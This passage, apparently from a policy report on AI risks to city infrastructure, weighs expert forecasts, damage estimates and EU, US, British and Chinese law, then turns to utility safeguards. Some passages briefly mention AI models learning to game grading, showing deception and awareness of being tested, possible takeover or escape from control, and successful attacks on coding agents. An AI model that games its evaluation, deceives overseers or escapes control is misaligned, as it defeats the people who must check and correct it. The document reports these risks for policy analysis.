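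Even in the sixth year, this city can regain control by borrowing instructors from a neighbouring utility, buying new hand controls and waiting three years. Recovery becomes much harder if the neighbours modernised at the same time, their experienced staff have also retired, and manufacturers have stopped making the controls.

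## How likely are large-scale failures, and how severe?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that AI will cause a large-scale failure. The newest expert estimates for the period to about 2030 range from well under 1% to more than 20%, largely because researchers asked about different events. Estimates of the damage are somewhat more reliable because cities have already had blackouts and cyber attacks, but they depend heavily on how long a service stays down.

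### What each kind of evidence can establish

Real incidents are the strongest evidence that a harm can happen, and investigators can often trace how it happened, but incidents are weak evidence of how often a rare disaster will occur. Investigators can also struggle to establish whether AI played a part, as in the July attacks on American water systems.

Controlled tests can isolate the effect of AI by holding other things fixed, and they can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, but they cannot measure how many people want to attack a city. Engineering models, such as grid simulations, estimate how far a failure would spread once it started, and researchers can check them against past blackouts. Historical comparisons show how bad similar failures have been, though those failures happened without advanced AI and may be a poor guide.

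Expert forecasts rank last, because nobody can check a forecast about 2050 for decades. But they are often the only source of a probability for an event that has never happened.

A rough formula shows how these kinds of evidence fit together:

expected disasters per year = attempts × share that succeed × share that spread widely

Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on a country's infrastructure, 10% succeed, and 1% of the successes spread widely. That gives 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50 years. If each of the three numbers could be up to three times higher or lower, the rate could range from one disaster every 1,350 years to one about every two years. Perfect tests might confirm the 10% success rate, but the range would still run from one disaster every 450 years to one every six years or slightly less.

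### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines systemic risks as risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. It covers only the labour market and human autonomy under that heading, and classes cyber attacks as malicious use and unreliable AI agents as malfunctions. In a separate chapter, it warns that reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure.

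The report found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers. Its evidence on human autonomy bears on whether staff could take over from a failing AI system. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The report describes as "highly speculative" the idea that many such individual losses could add up to a breakdown of institutions.

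The Safety Report describes its evidence as uneven, with robust data on harms from AI-generated media and on cyber security, but a reliance on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. It judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control, although they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and models have since completed simulated cyberattacks that none could finish then, so its cyber findings probably understate the current risk.

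In a newer assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 scientists conclude that AI agents "dramatically expand" the range of possible attacks on critical infrastructure, including attacks on the AI itself. In documented tests, attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. But the panel could not draw confident conclusions about the labour market or about how well existing rules work. The two reports broadly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the United Nations panel, which repeatedly cites the earlier report.

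### Why a clean record proves little

ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has followed. If the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, the chance of four clean years in a row is (1 − p)⁴. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 53%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

At 95% confidence, the record alone is compatible with any yearly probability up to about 53%, though hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high. Ruling out a risk above 1% a year would take about 300 years without a large-scale failure.

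The absence of a large-scale failure so far slightly favors lower estimates of the risk. Suppose someone in 2022 thought yearly risks of 1% and 10% were equally plausible. Four years without a large-scale failure would have a 96% chance of happening if the risk were 1% and a 66% chance if it were 10%. This person should now give the 1% figure a probability of about 59%, up from 50%.

The annual risk of catastrophe is probably not constant, because models have become far more capable and more organisations use them. If the risk were 0.1% in the first year and doubled every year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 98.5%, but the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years would be about 42%. These numbers are invented, and the risk could also fall if defences improve faster than attacks. Four years without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the risk is rising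 or falling.

### What forecasters expect

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November 2026 that the country was likely to face AI cyber attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). Even an attack that caused no disruption would fulfil this forecast. On that reading it is fairly modest, since in August American agencies had already described attackers using AI against industrial controllers.

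In its annual report, the centre expects AI mainly to scale up existing methods. Horne's example fits that view. He said hackers had not needed AI to turn up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigerators, which were old, connected directly to the internet and protected by default passwords. A week before his speech, however, companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites. If such discoveries become routine, attackers will have many more flaws to exploit.

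Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a much more alarming forecast the same month. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. But "high" could mean 10% or 60%, and one expert's judgement, however well informed, is weaker evidence than a panel's answers to a precise question.

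#### Two expert panels

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) in May and June. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks.

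Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that, if such an event happens, it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance by then of roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a large city. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York alone. A similar blackout caused by AI could meet that threshold, even if the power came back within two days.

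The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended strongly on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

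A second panel was much more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

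Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including 21% for weapons and cyber attacks and 18% for power centralisation. Assuming "pragmatic" safeguards, their estimate for weapons and cyber attacks fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those safeguards vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

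These figures should not be added up, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance. By contrast, if 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely.

Even so, the two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. One panel put the chance at 21% for weapons and cyber attacks alone, while the other's answers imply about 16% for any AI-driven event, even with a far lower threshold for deaths. The definition of financial loss may explain part of the gap. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five such years would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster, so an expert who counted accumulated losses could easily give a high estimate. The panel with the 16% estimate was asked about a single event, which makes it a better guide to sudden failures.

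Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups' median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment: 5% among AI researchers in 2023, and around 50% among people who later chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. The questions were worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in between, but self-selection probably explains much of the difference. The Delphi experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people who specialize in a danger may be inclined to rate it highly.

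#### How good are the forecasters?

Few AI forecasts have reached their deadlines. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. A two-hour outage could have been enough to qualify. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no qualifying attack occurred. This is only weak evidence that they forecast well, because the final estimate dates from when little time remained for an attack. Attackers hit the Minnesota water systems less than four weeks after the deadline, but those attacks would probably not have counted even if they had come earlier, because there was no public evidence that they involved AI.

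Experts have done worse at predicting AI's abilities, and have tended to expect slower progress than occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at essentially every task by 2060, but by the 2023 survey that date had moved to 2047. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise expected its Zero Energy test network to hold out much longer than it did. This record suggests giving more weight to experts' forecasts of rapid progress than to their forecasts of slow progress, though it doesn't show that they also underestimate disasters.

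Public opinion also varies between surveys. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues found in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* that 400 American voters rated AI risks as more likely and more damaging than 120 AI researchers did. In the 2026 panel the public was the less worried group, although the questions were different.

### How much damage could one failure do?

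ABC News reports that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, and a single attack in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million in direct losses. The costliest cyber attack on record, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, so a $100 billion attack would be about ten times as costly as any so far.

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack in which malware physically damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The attack leaves 93 million people without power, some for weeks. It costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, including lost sales and broken supply chains. Lloyd's considered the attack improbable but likely enough for insurers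 to prepare for.

The 2003 blackout hit much of the same region, cut power to about 50 million people and cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. The hypothetical attack would affect fewer than twice as many people but cost at least 24 times as much, mainly because damaged generators take so long to replace. The estimate therefore depends on whether attackers could wreck heavy machinery, and no published test has shown that AI can do that to a working power station.

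Lloyd's and Cambridge published a second scenario in 2023, in which an attack on a major payments system disrupts businesses around the world. The weighted average cost to the world economy is $3.5 trillion over five years, with estimates ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Almost every business depends on payments, so a loss far larger than that from a regional blackout is plausible. But the highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, and Lloyd's sells insurance against such events. Neither scenario depends on AI, which would affect the likelihood of the attack more than its cost.

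The expected yearly cost of an event is its damage multiplied by its yearly probability. For a $100 billion event, that is $100 million at a probability of 0.1%, $1 billion at 1% and $10 billion at 10%. Protections that cost $200 million a year and halve the probability would pay for themselves if the original probability is above 0.4%, because they would then prevent more than $200 million a year in expected damage. A government can often judge whether the probability is above such a threshold even when it cannot estimate the probability itself. The threshold should be lower if people may die, or if the loss is too large for a city to recover from.

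### The sceptical case

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting slower and more manageable effects. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society over decades. Both also contributed to the Safety Report, so their view comes from within the field.

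Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a new ability has little effect until it becomes a product and organisations then change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers demand evidence first. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

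They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A utility can limit an agent's access, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other unreliable machinery. Defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. In an earlier essay, the two argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on. The wide gap between the two expert panels supports their argument.

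The best argument against relying on slow adoption for protection is that it restrains operators much more than attackers. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas a small waterworks may take years to replace a default password. Operators that are cautious about putting AI in the control room are often slow to fix everything else too. A systemic failure also doesn't require wide adoption, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

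Slow adoption is also a prediction and could be wrong. The United Nations panel contrasts electricity, which took decades to reach most households, with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that trying a chatbot is very different from letting it run a pump. The utilities' reports to New York's regulator should begin to show whether adoption in infrastructure is closer to that of electricity or ChatGPT. For now, the sceptical case seems strong against the idea that AI will soon run whole cities, but considerably weaker against the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

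### The main risks compared

The severity column describes a bad but plausible outcome, except for takeover, where it gives the worst case.

| Risk | Observed harm | Test evidence | Possible severity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure | Attackers have used AI-written tools, but no public evidence links AI to an outage | Strong for company networks, limited for industrial equipment | Millions of people without power or water, possibly for weeks | High, because it depends on attackers' motives and on defences |
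| AI running equipment badly | Driverless cars have blocked streets and emergency crews | Good average results in simulations, with occasional severe failures | Loss of one city's water or power | High, because few utilities disclose how they use AI |
| Failure of a shared model or supplier | Worldwide IT outages, not caused by AI | Different models often make the same mistakes | Many cities lose services at once | High, because nobody knows how many utilities share a model |
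| Data centres straining the grid | Sudden losses of up to about 4,000 megawatts of demand, without a blackout | Well-understood physics and detailed grid models | Regional blackouts or shortages | Moderate |
| Loss of office jobs | Weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Comparisons of payroll records, which do not prove the cause | Billions of dollars in lost tax revenue for a large city | High about the cause and the speed |
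| False information | Delayed trains and unnecessary inspections | Strong evidence of persuasion in experiments | A failed evacuation or a disputed election | High outside experiments |
| Faulty automated decisions | Unlawful debts for some 433,000 Australians, without modern AI | Chatbots have given illegal advice | Hundreds of thousands of people wrongly billed or refused help | Low about whether it can happen, moderate about how often |
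| Gradual loss of human control | None measured | Early signs of lost skills and too much trust in AI | Possibly permanent loss of influence | Very high |
| Takeover by an AI system | None | Some deception and awareness of being tested | Human extinction | Very high, with experts far apart |

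## What do existing laws require?

Existing laws put most of their duties on the developers of the largest AI models and on the owners of infrastructure. They require much less of a utility that uses an AI model to control its pumps. The EU has adopted detailed rules for such uses, but in July 2026 it postponed them until December 2027. In the United States, companies that run the high-voltage grid must meet federal security standards, while water utilities have little more than a duty to plan.

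| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and operators | Manage risks, keep logs, ensure human oversight | December 2027 for most infrastructure |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Infrastructure owners | Secure computer systems, report incidents | October 2024, though many countries were late |
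| EU critical entities directive (CER) | Owners that governments designate | Assess all risks, prepare for disruption | About ten months after an owner receives notice |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents sooner | January 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Operators | Write a risk policy | April 2025 |
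| US grid security standards | Power and grid companies | Secure control systems, report attacks | In stages from 2008 |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act | Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people | Assess risks, plan for emergencies | In stages from 2020 |

### AI as a safety component in the EU

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", whatever model they run on. These include its use as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that balances the load on a grid or operates its switches would count as high-risk, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

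The developer (the "provider" in the Act) must manage the system's risks throughout its life, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. For systems used in infrastructure, the developer generally checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The operator must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to watch the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

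Public bodies that use high-risk AI systems outside infrastructure must assess the effect on people's rights and register their use in an EU database. Operators of infrastructure AI have neither duty. National registers will list infrastructure AI systems but not the utilities that use them, so regulators will not be able to tell from the registers how many utilities share a supplier.

Whether a system counts as a safety component is not always obvious. The supplier of the hypothetical pump scheduler that emptied a town's tank could argue that its software only saves electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance and efficiency. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a town without water for its fire hoses is in danger.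 If a separate controller always kept a reserve in the tank, the scheduler's failure might endanger nobody, and the high-risk rules might not apply. This would give suppliers a sensible incentive to include a separate controller, which is also the better protection.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They delayed the high-risk rules for most infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. AI in machinery will come under separate machinery rules, which the European Commission must bring to a similar standard by August 2028.

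Lawmakers gave late technical standards as a main reason. A developer that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Systems already in use get a further exemption. If a utility installs an AI system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The developer can keep selling new units of the same design without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless, but a privately owned utility could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. For a system built on a general-purpose model, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators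 treat the developer's regular updates as significant changes.

### Duties on the developers of the largest models

The AI Act's other route starts from the model instead of its use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just cross the threshold:

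6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Designation matters because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

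The developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

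A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. It lists four risks developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. European Parliament researchers point out that the code, unlike an official standard, does not give developers who follow it a presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

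Of the four named risks, cyber attacks are the most relevant to a waterworks. A developer must also look for other systemic risks, but does not have to examine how well its model would run a particular city's pumps.

### EU duties that apply with or without AI

NIS2 covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and several other sectors, and generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must analyse the risks to their computer systems, check their suppliers' security and plan how to keep operating in a crisis. After a significant incident they have 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and a month for a final report. A software failure can count as an incident even if nobody attacked the system.

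NIS2 binds utilities through national laws, which EU governments had to pass by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so.

The critical entities directive, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025), covers every other kind of danger, from floods to sabotage. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations that essential services depend on, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Implements New Critical Infrastructure Risk System*. Each organisation then has nine months from receiving notice to assess its risks. A utility that received notice in mid-August 2026, for example, has until mid-May 2027, and must prepare for disruption and report incidents from mid-June.

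This risk assessment must cover how far other sectors depend on the organisation and how far it depends on them, which makes the directive the EU law that deals most directly with cascading failures. The directive does not mention AI, but a water utility that relies on a distant data centre ought to consider what happens when the connection fails.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident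 that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone could die imminently, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

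New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. When lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's.

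The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped someone's control, or carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that misjudges demand and leaves a city without water has done none of these things, so the law treats such errors much less seriously than malicious behaviour. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests. State officials may share them with other public bodies but do not have to, so a utility might never learn of a serious incident involving the model it uses.

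Montana is unusual in regulating the operator. Its law applies when AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" that controls critical infrastructure. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy, but only "after deploying the system". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) sets no deadline, penalty or duty to report failures. It exempts language tools that answer questions or make recommendations if they are subject to a policy against unlawful content, so a chatbot that advises the control room would probably be exempt.

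Montana's bill would originally have required operators to be able to return infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time, and to test every year that they could keep it running without the AI. Lawmakers removed both duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, complaining of "fear-mongering" in other states that makes things "unfair to business".

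Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so the future of all three is uncertain.

### Why the grid has rules and water does not

After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the American grid mandatory. NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them. The security standards require companies to list their important control systems, restrict access to them, check suppliers, document software changes and rehearse recovery. Companies have one hour to report an attack that has compromised or disrupted such a system. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and in 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

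These standards were not designed for AI. They require a company to identify and protect each device, which is difficult when a model runs in someone else's data centre. They mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, so they leave out most of the local wires that carry power to homes. The local grids on which Subrahmanyam and Choudhary tested language models would generally fall outside them.

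In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check water utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and two industry associations sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and skipped the required public consultation. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Sabin describes this as part of a wider pattern of legal, political and funding obstacles to stronger security rules.

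American water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, including risks to automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan. Most American water systems are too small for this requirement to apply. Those it covers must certify to the EPA that they have done both, but they do not submit the assessment. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were not fully complying.

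The difference makes some engineering sense, because one careless power company can endanger its neighbours on the same grid, while most water networks are separate. But shared contractors and controllers already weaken that separation, and a shared AI supplier would weaken it further.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general law on AI, but its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require large operators of essential services to secure their computer systems and report significant disruptions within 72 hours, with a maximum fine of £17 million. The regulations apply to companies that supply drinking water to at least 200,000 people and to electricity generators with at least two gigawatts of capacity. The "tiny" generator that hackers shut down in July 2026 would be far below that threshold unless its owner had a large fleet. In November 2025 the government introduced a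 bill to extend the regulations to data centres and IT service companies.

English water companies must be able to provide at least 10 litres of water per person per day when the mains fail. This duty applies whether a burst pipe, a hacker or an AI model caused the failure.

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its Interim Measures of 2023 exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a model running pumps inside a utility. The utility would still have duties as an infrastructure owner under regulations in force since September 2021, which require operators of "critical information infrastructure" to maintain a dedicated security team and test their systems at least once a year.

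Since November 2025, these Chinese operators have had at most one hour to report a serious incident, and the definition of an incident includes software defects. This is the shortest deadline described here for reporting a failure without an attacker, though outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials enforce it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if infrastructure loses its main functions.

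### A worked case: the pumps stop

Suppose a city-owned water utility in the EU, with 300 staff, connects a leading general-purpose model to its pumps. In December 2026 a level sensor sticks and the model lets the tanks run dry. About 100,000 people have no water for 18 hours, but nobody is seriously hurt.

Before the failure, the developer had to assess the model's systemic risks, but not how well it could run pumps. NIS2 required the utility to analyse the risks to its computer systems, and that analysis should have covered the model and the sensor. If the government had designated the utility as critical that summer, the utility's wider risk assessment would not be due until 2027. The AI Act gave the utility only general duties, such as helping its staff understand AI.

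The utility must now report the failure under NIS2, with the first warning due within 24 hours. The developer probably has nothing to report. Under the AI Act, disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and the water came back after 18 hours. Serious harm to health, property or the environment would also count, so the developer could have to report if the loss of water badly hurt even one patient.

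Suppose the utility instead installs the same system in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have started. Because the model's developer did not sell it as a pump controller, the utility legally becomes the provider by using it as one. It then has to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and certify the system, and most utilities have never done similar work.

The utility would need the developer's help, but the amended Act lets the original supplier of an AI system refuse if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. Another provision requires the utility and whoever supplies the model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the utility needs. A developer that does not want the business could decline to sign, and the utility could not then lawfully use the model to control the pumps. That might be the right result if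 the developer considers its model unsafe for the purpose.

Several duties would belong to nobody, even in 2028:

- Nobody would have to find out how many other utilities run their pumps with the same model.
- No law sets a notice period before the developer updates the model, although the utility could ask for one in its contract.
- The AI Act requires that people can stop the system, and NIS2 requires a plan for keeping the service going. Neither specifically requires enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand.

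In an American city, the law would require even less. The utility would have had to consider its automated systems in the assessment it does every five years, and federal drinking-water rules would require it to warn customers within 24 hours if the failure threatened their health. The utility would not have to mention that AI was involved. A 2022 law orders CISA to require reports of major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the reporting duty starts only when CISA's rule takes effect, and it is aimed more at attacks than at mistakes.

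If an AI model operated a pump incorrectly because of a misleading sensor reading and 60 people died, the developer might have nothing to report under California's or New York's law, because neither lists this kind of accident as a catastrophe. A regulator could try to classify it as a loss of control, which is reportable if it kills or injures someone, but that would be hard to justify if the model had been following its instructions.

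### Too much law, or too little?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendments gave more time without fixing this. The worked case partly supports this criticism, since a utility could end up with a manufacturer's duties for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

The cost of compliance is a bigger problem for small towns. If documenting and testing a system costs €200,000, a city of a million pays 20 cents per resident and a town of 5,000 pays €40. The amended Act gives small companies simpler paperwork, but a city-owned utility may not qualify because the EU's usual definition of a small company excludes most firms under public control.

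Others think the laws have too many gaps. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of California's law will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness in a law built on disclosure, because the companies that hide problems best are the least likely to be penalized. The law's whistleblower protections help, but an engineer at an AI company is unlikely to know how a distant waterworks uses the company's model.

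The objection about cost is strongest against duties that nobody yet knows how to meet. Without the technical standards, a utility could have spent heavily in August 2026 and still not known whether it complied. The objection is much weaker against basic security measures, because taking a controller off the public internet or changing its password costs far less than certifying an AI system.

The EU's 16-month postponement of its rules also creates risks. At the doubling rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would grow about tenfold in that time. Existing systems are also exempt, so a private utility that installs an AI controller in November 2027 can avoid rules that would apply if it installed the controller a month later. Some utilities may therefore hurry to install AI before the deadline, even though waiting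 for the standards would be safer.

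## What can cities and utilities do themselves?

Utilities can limit the harm from AI-assisted attacks and faulty AI, mostly with engineering practices that are older than AI. After a cyber attack cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by closing circuit breakers by hand. Many small utilities lack the staff and money to prepare for such an attack. Several programmes began offering them free help in 2026, but none has yet published evidence that its help prevents successful attacks.

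Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that restraining developers will not be enough, because building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it. They sort the other options by when they take effect. Society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it so that it does no damage, or remedy the damage before it grows. A water utility can use the same order, including for risks from its own AI.

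| Measure | Role | Main cost | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated control network | Avoid | Staff must travel to equipment they used to adjust remotely | Malicious software on a contractor's laptop |
| Trial before AI gets control | Avoid | Months of paying for both the AI and the old method | Failures in conditions the trial never met |
| Hard physical limits | Defend | Less freedom to run equipment cheaply | Bad decisions within the limits |
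| Tested manual fallback | Remedy | Wages, training and drills | Failures too fast for people to catch |
| Second supplier | Remedy | Another contract and another round of tests | Faults that both suppliers share |

### Isolating the controls

An isolated control network has no connection that would let someone on the internet or in the utility's offices send a command to a pump. The July 2026 attackers reached water controllers through the public internet, so that method would have failed against utilities that had disconnected their controllers from it.

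An AI system can still receive data from an isolated network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, recommends pushing data out of the control network without giving the AI ongoing access to that network. One-way hardware can carry sensor readings to a model but physically cannot carry anything back. Staff read the model's advice and make any changes themselves.

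A model in a distant data centre cannot run pumps through a one-way link, so a utility that puts one in charge must open a path that an intruder might also use. CISA suggests asking whether the supplier can run the system on the utility's premises without a constant internet connection. An on-site system would also keep working if the telephone network failed. Models small enough for a local computer are usually weaker than the leading ones, but scheduling a few pumps should not need a leading model.

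Isolation can work technically without keeping a service running. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution, and many petrol stations ran dry. A utility therefore needs to know beforehand how it would operate without its billing system and email, and how it would check whether the intruders had reached other systems.

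### Trying AI before giving it control

Under the international guidance, a utility should first check whether an established technology would already do the job. If AI is still the best option, the utility should test it on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment that serves no customers, and only then on the live system. In the guidance's hypothetical example, AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the owner decides in advance that the system must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Setting these targets before the trial makes it harder to declare a disappointing result a success.

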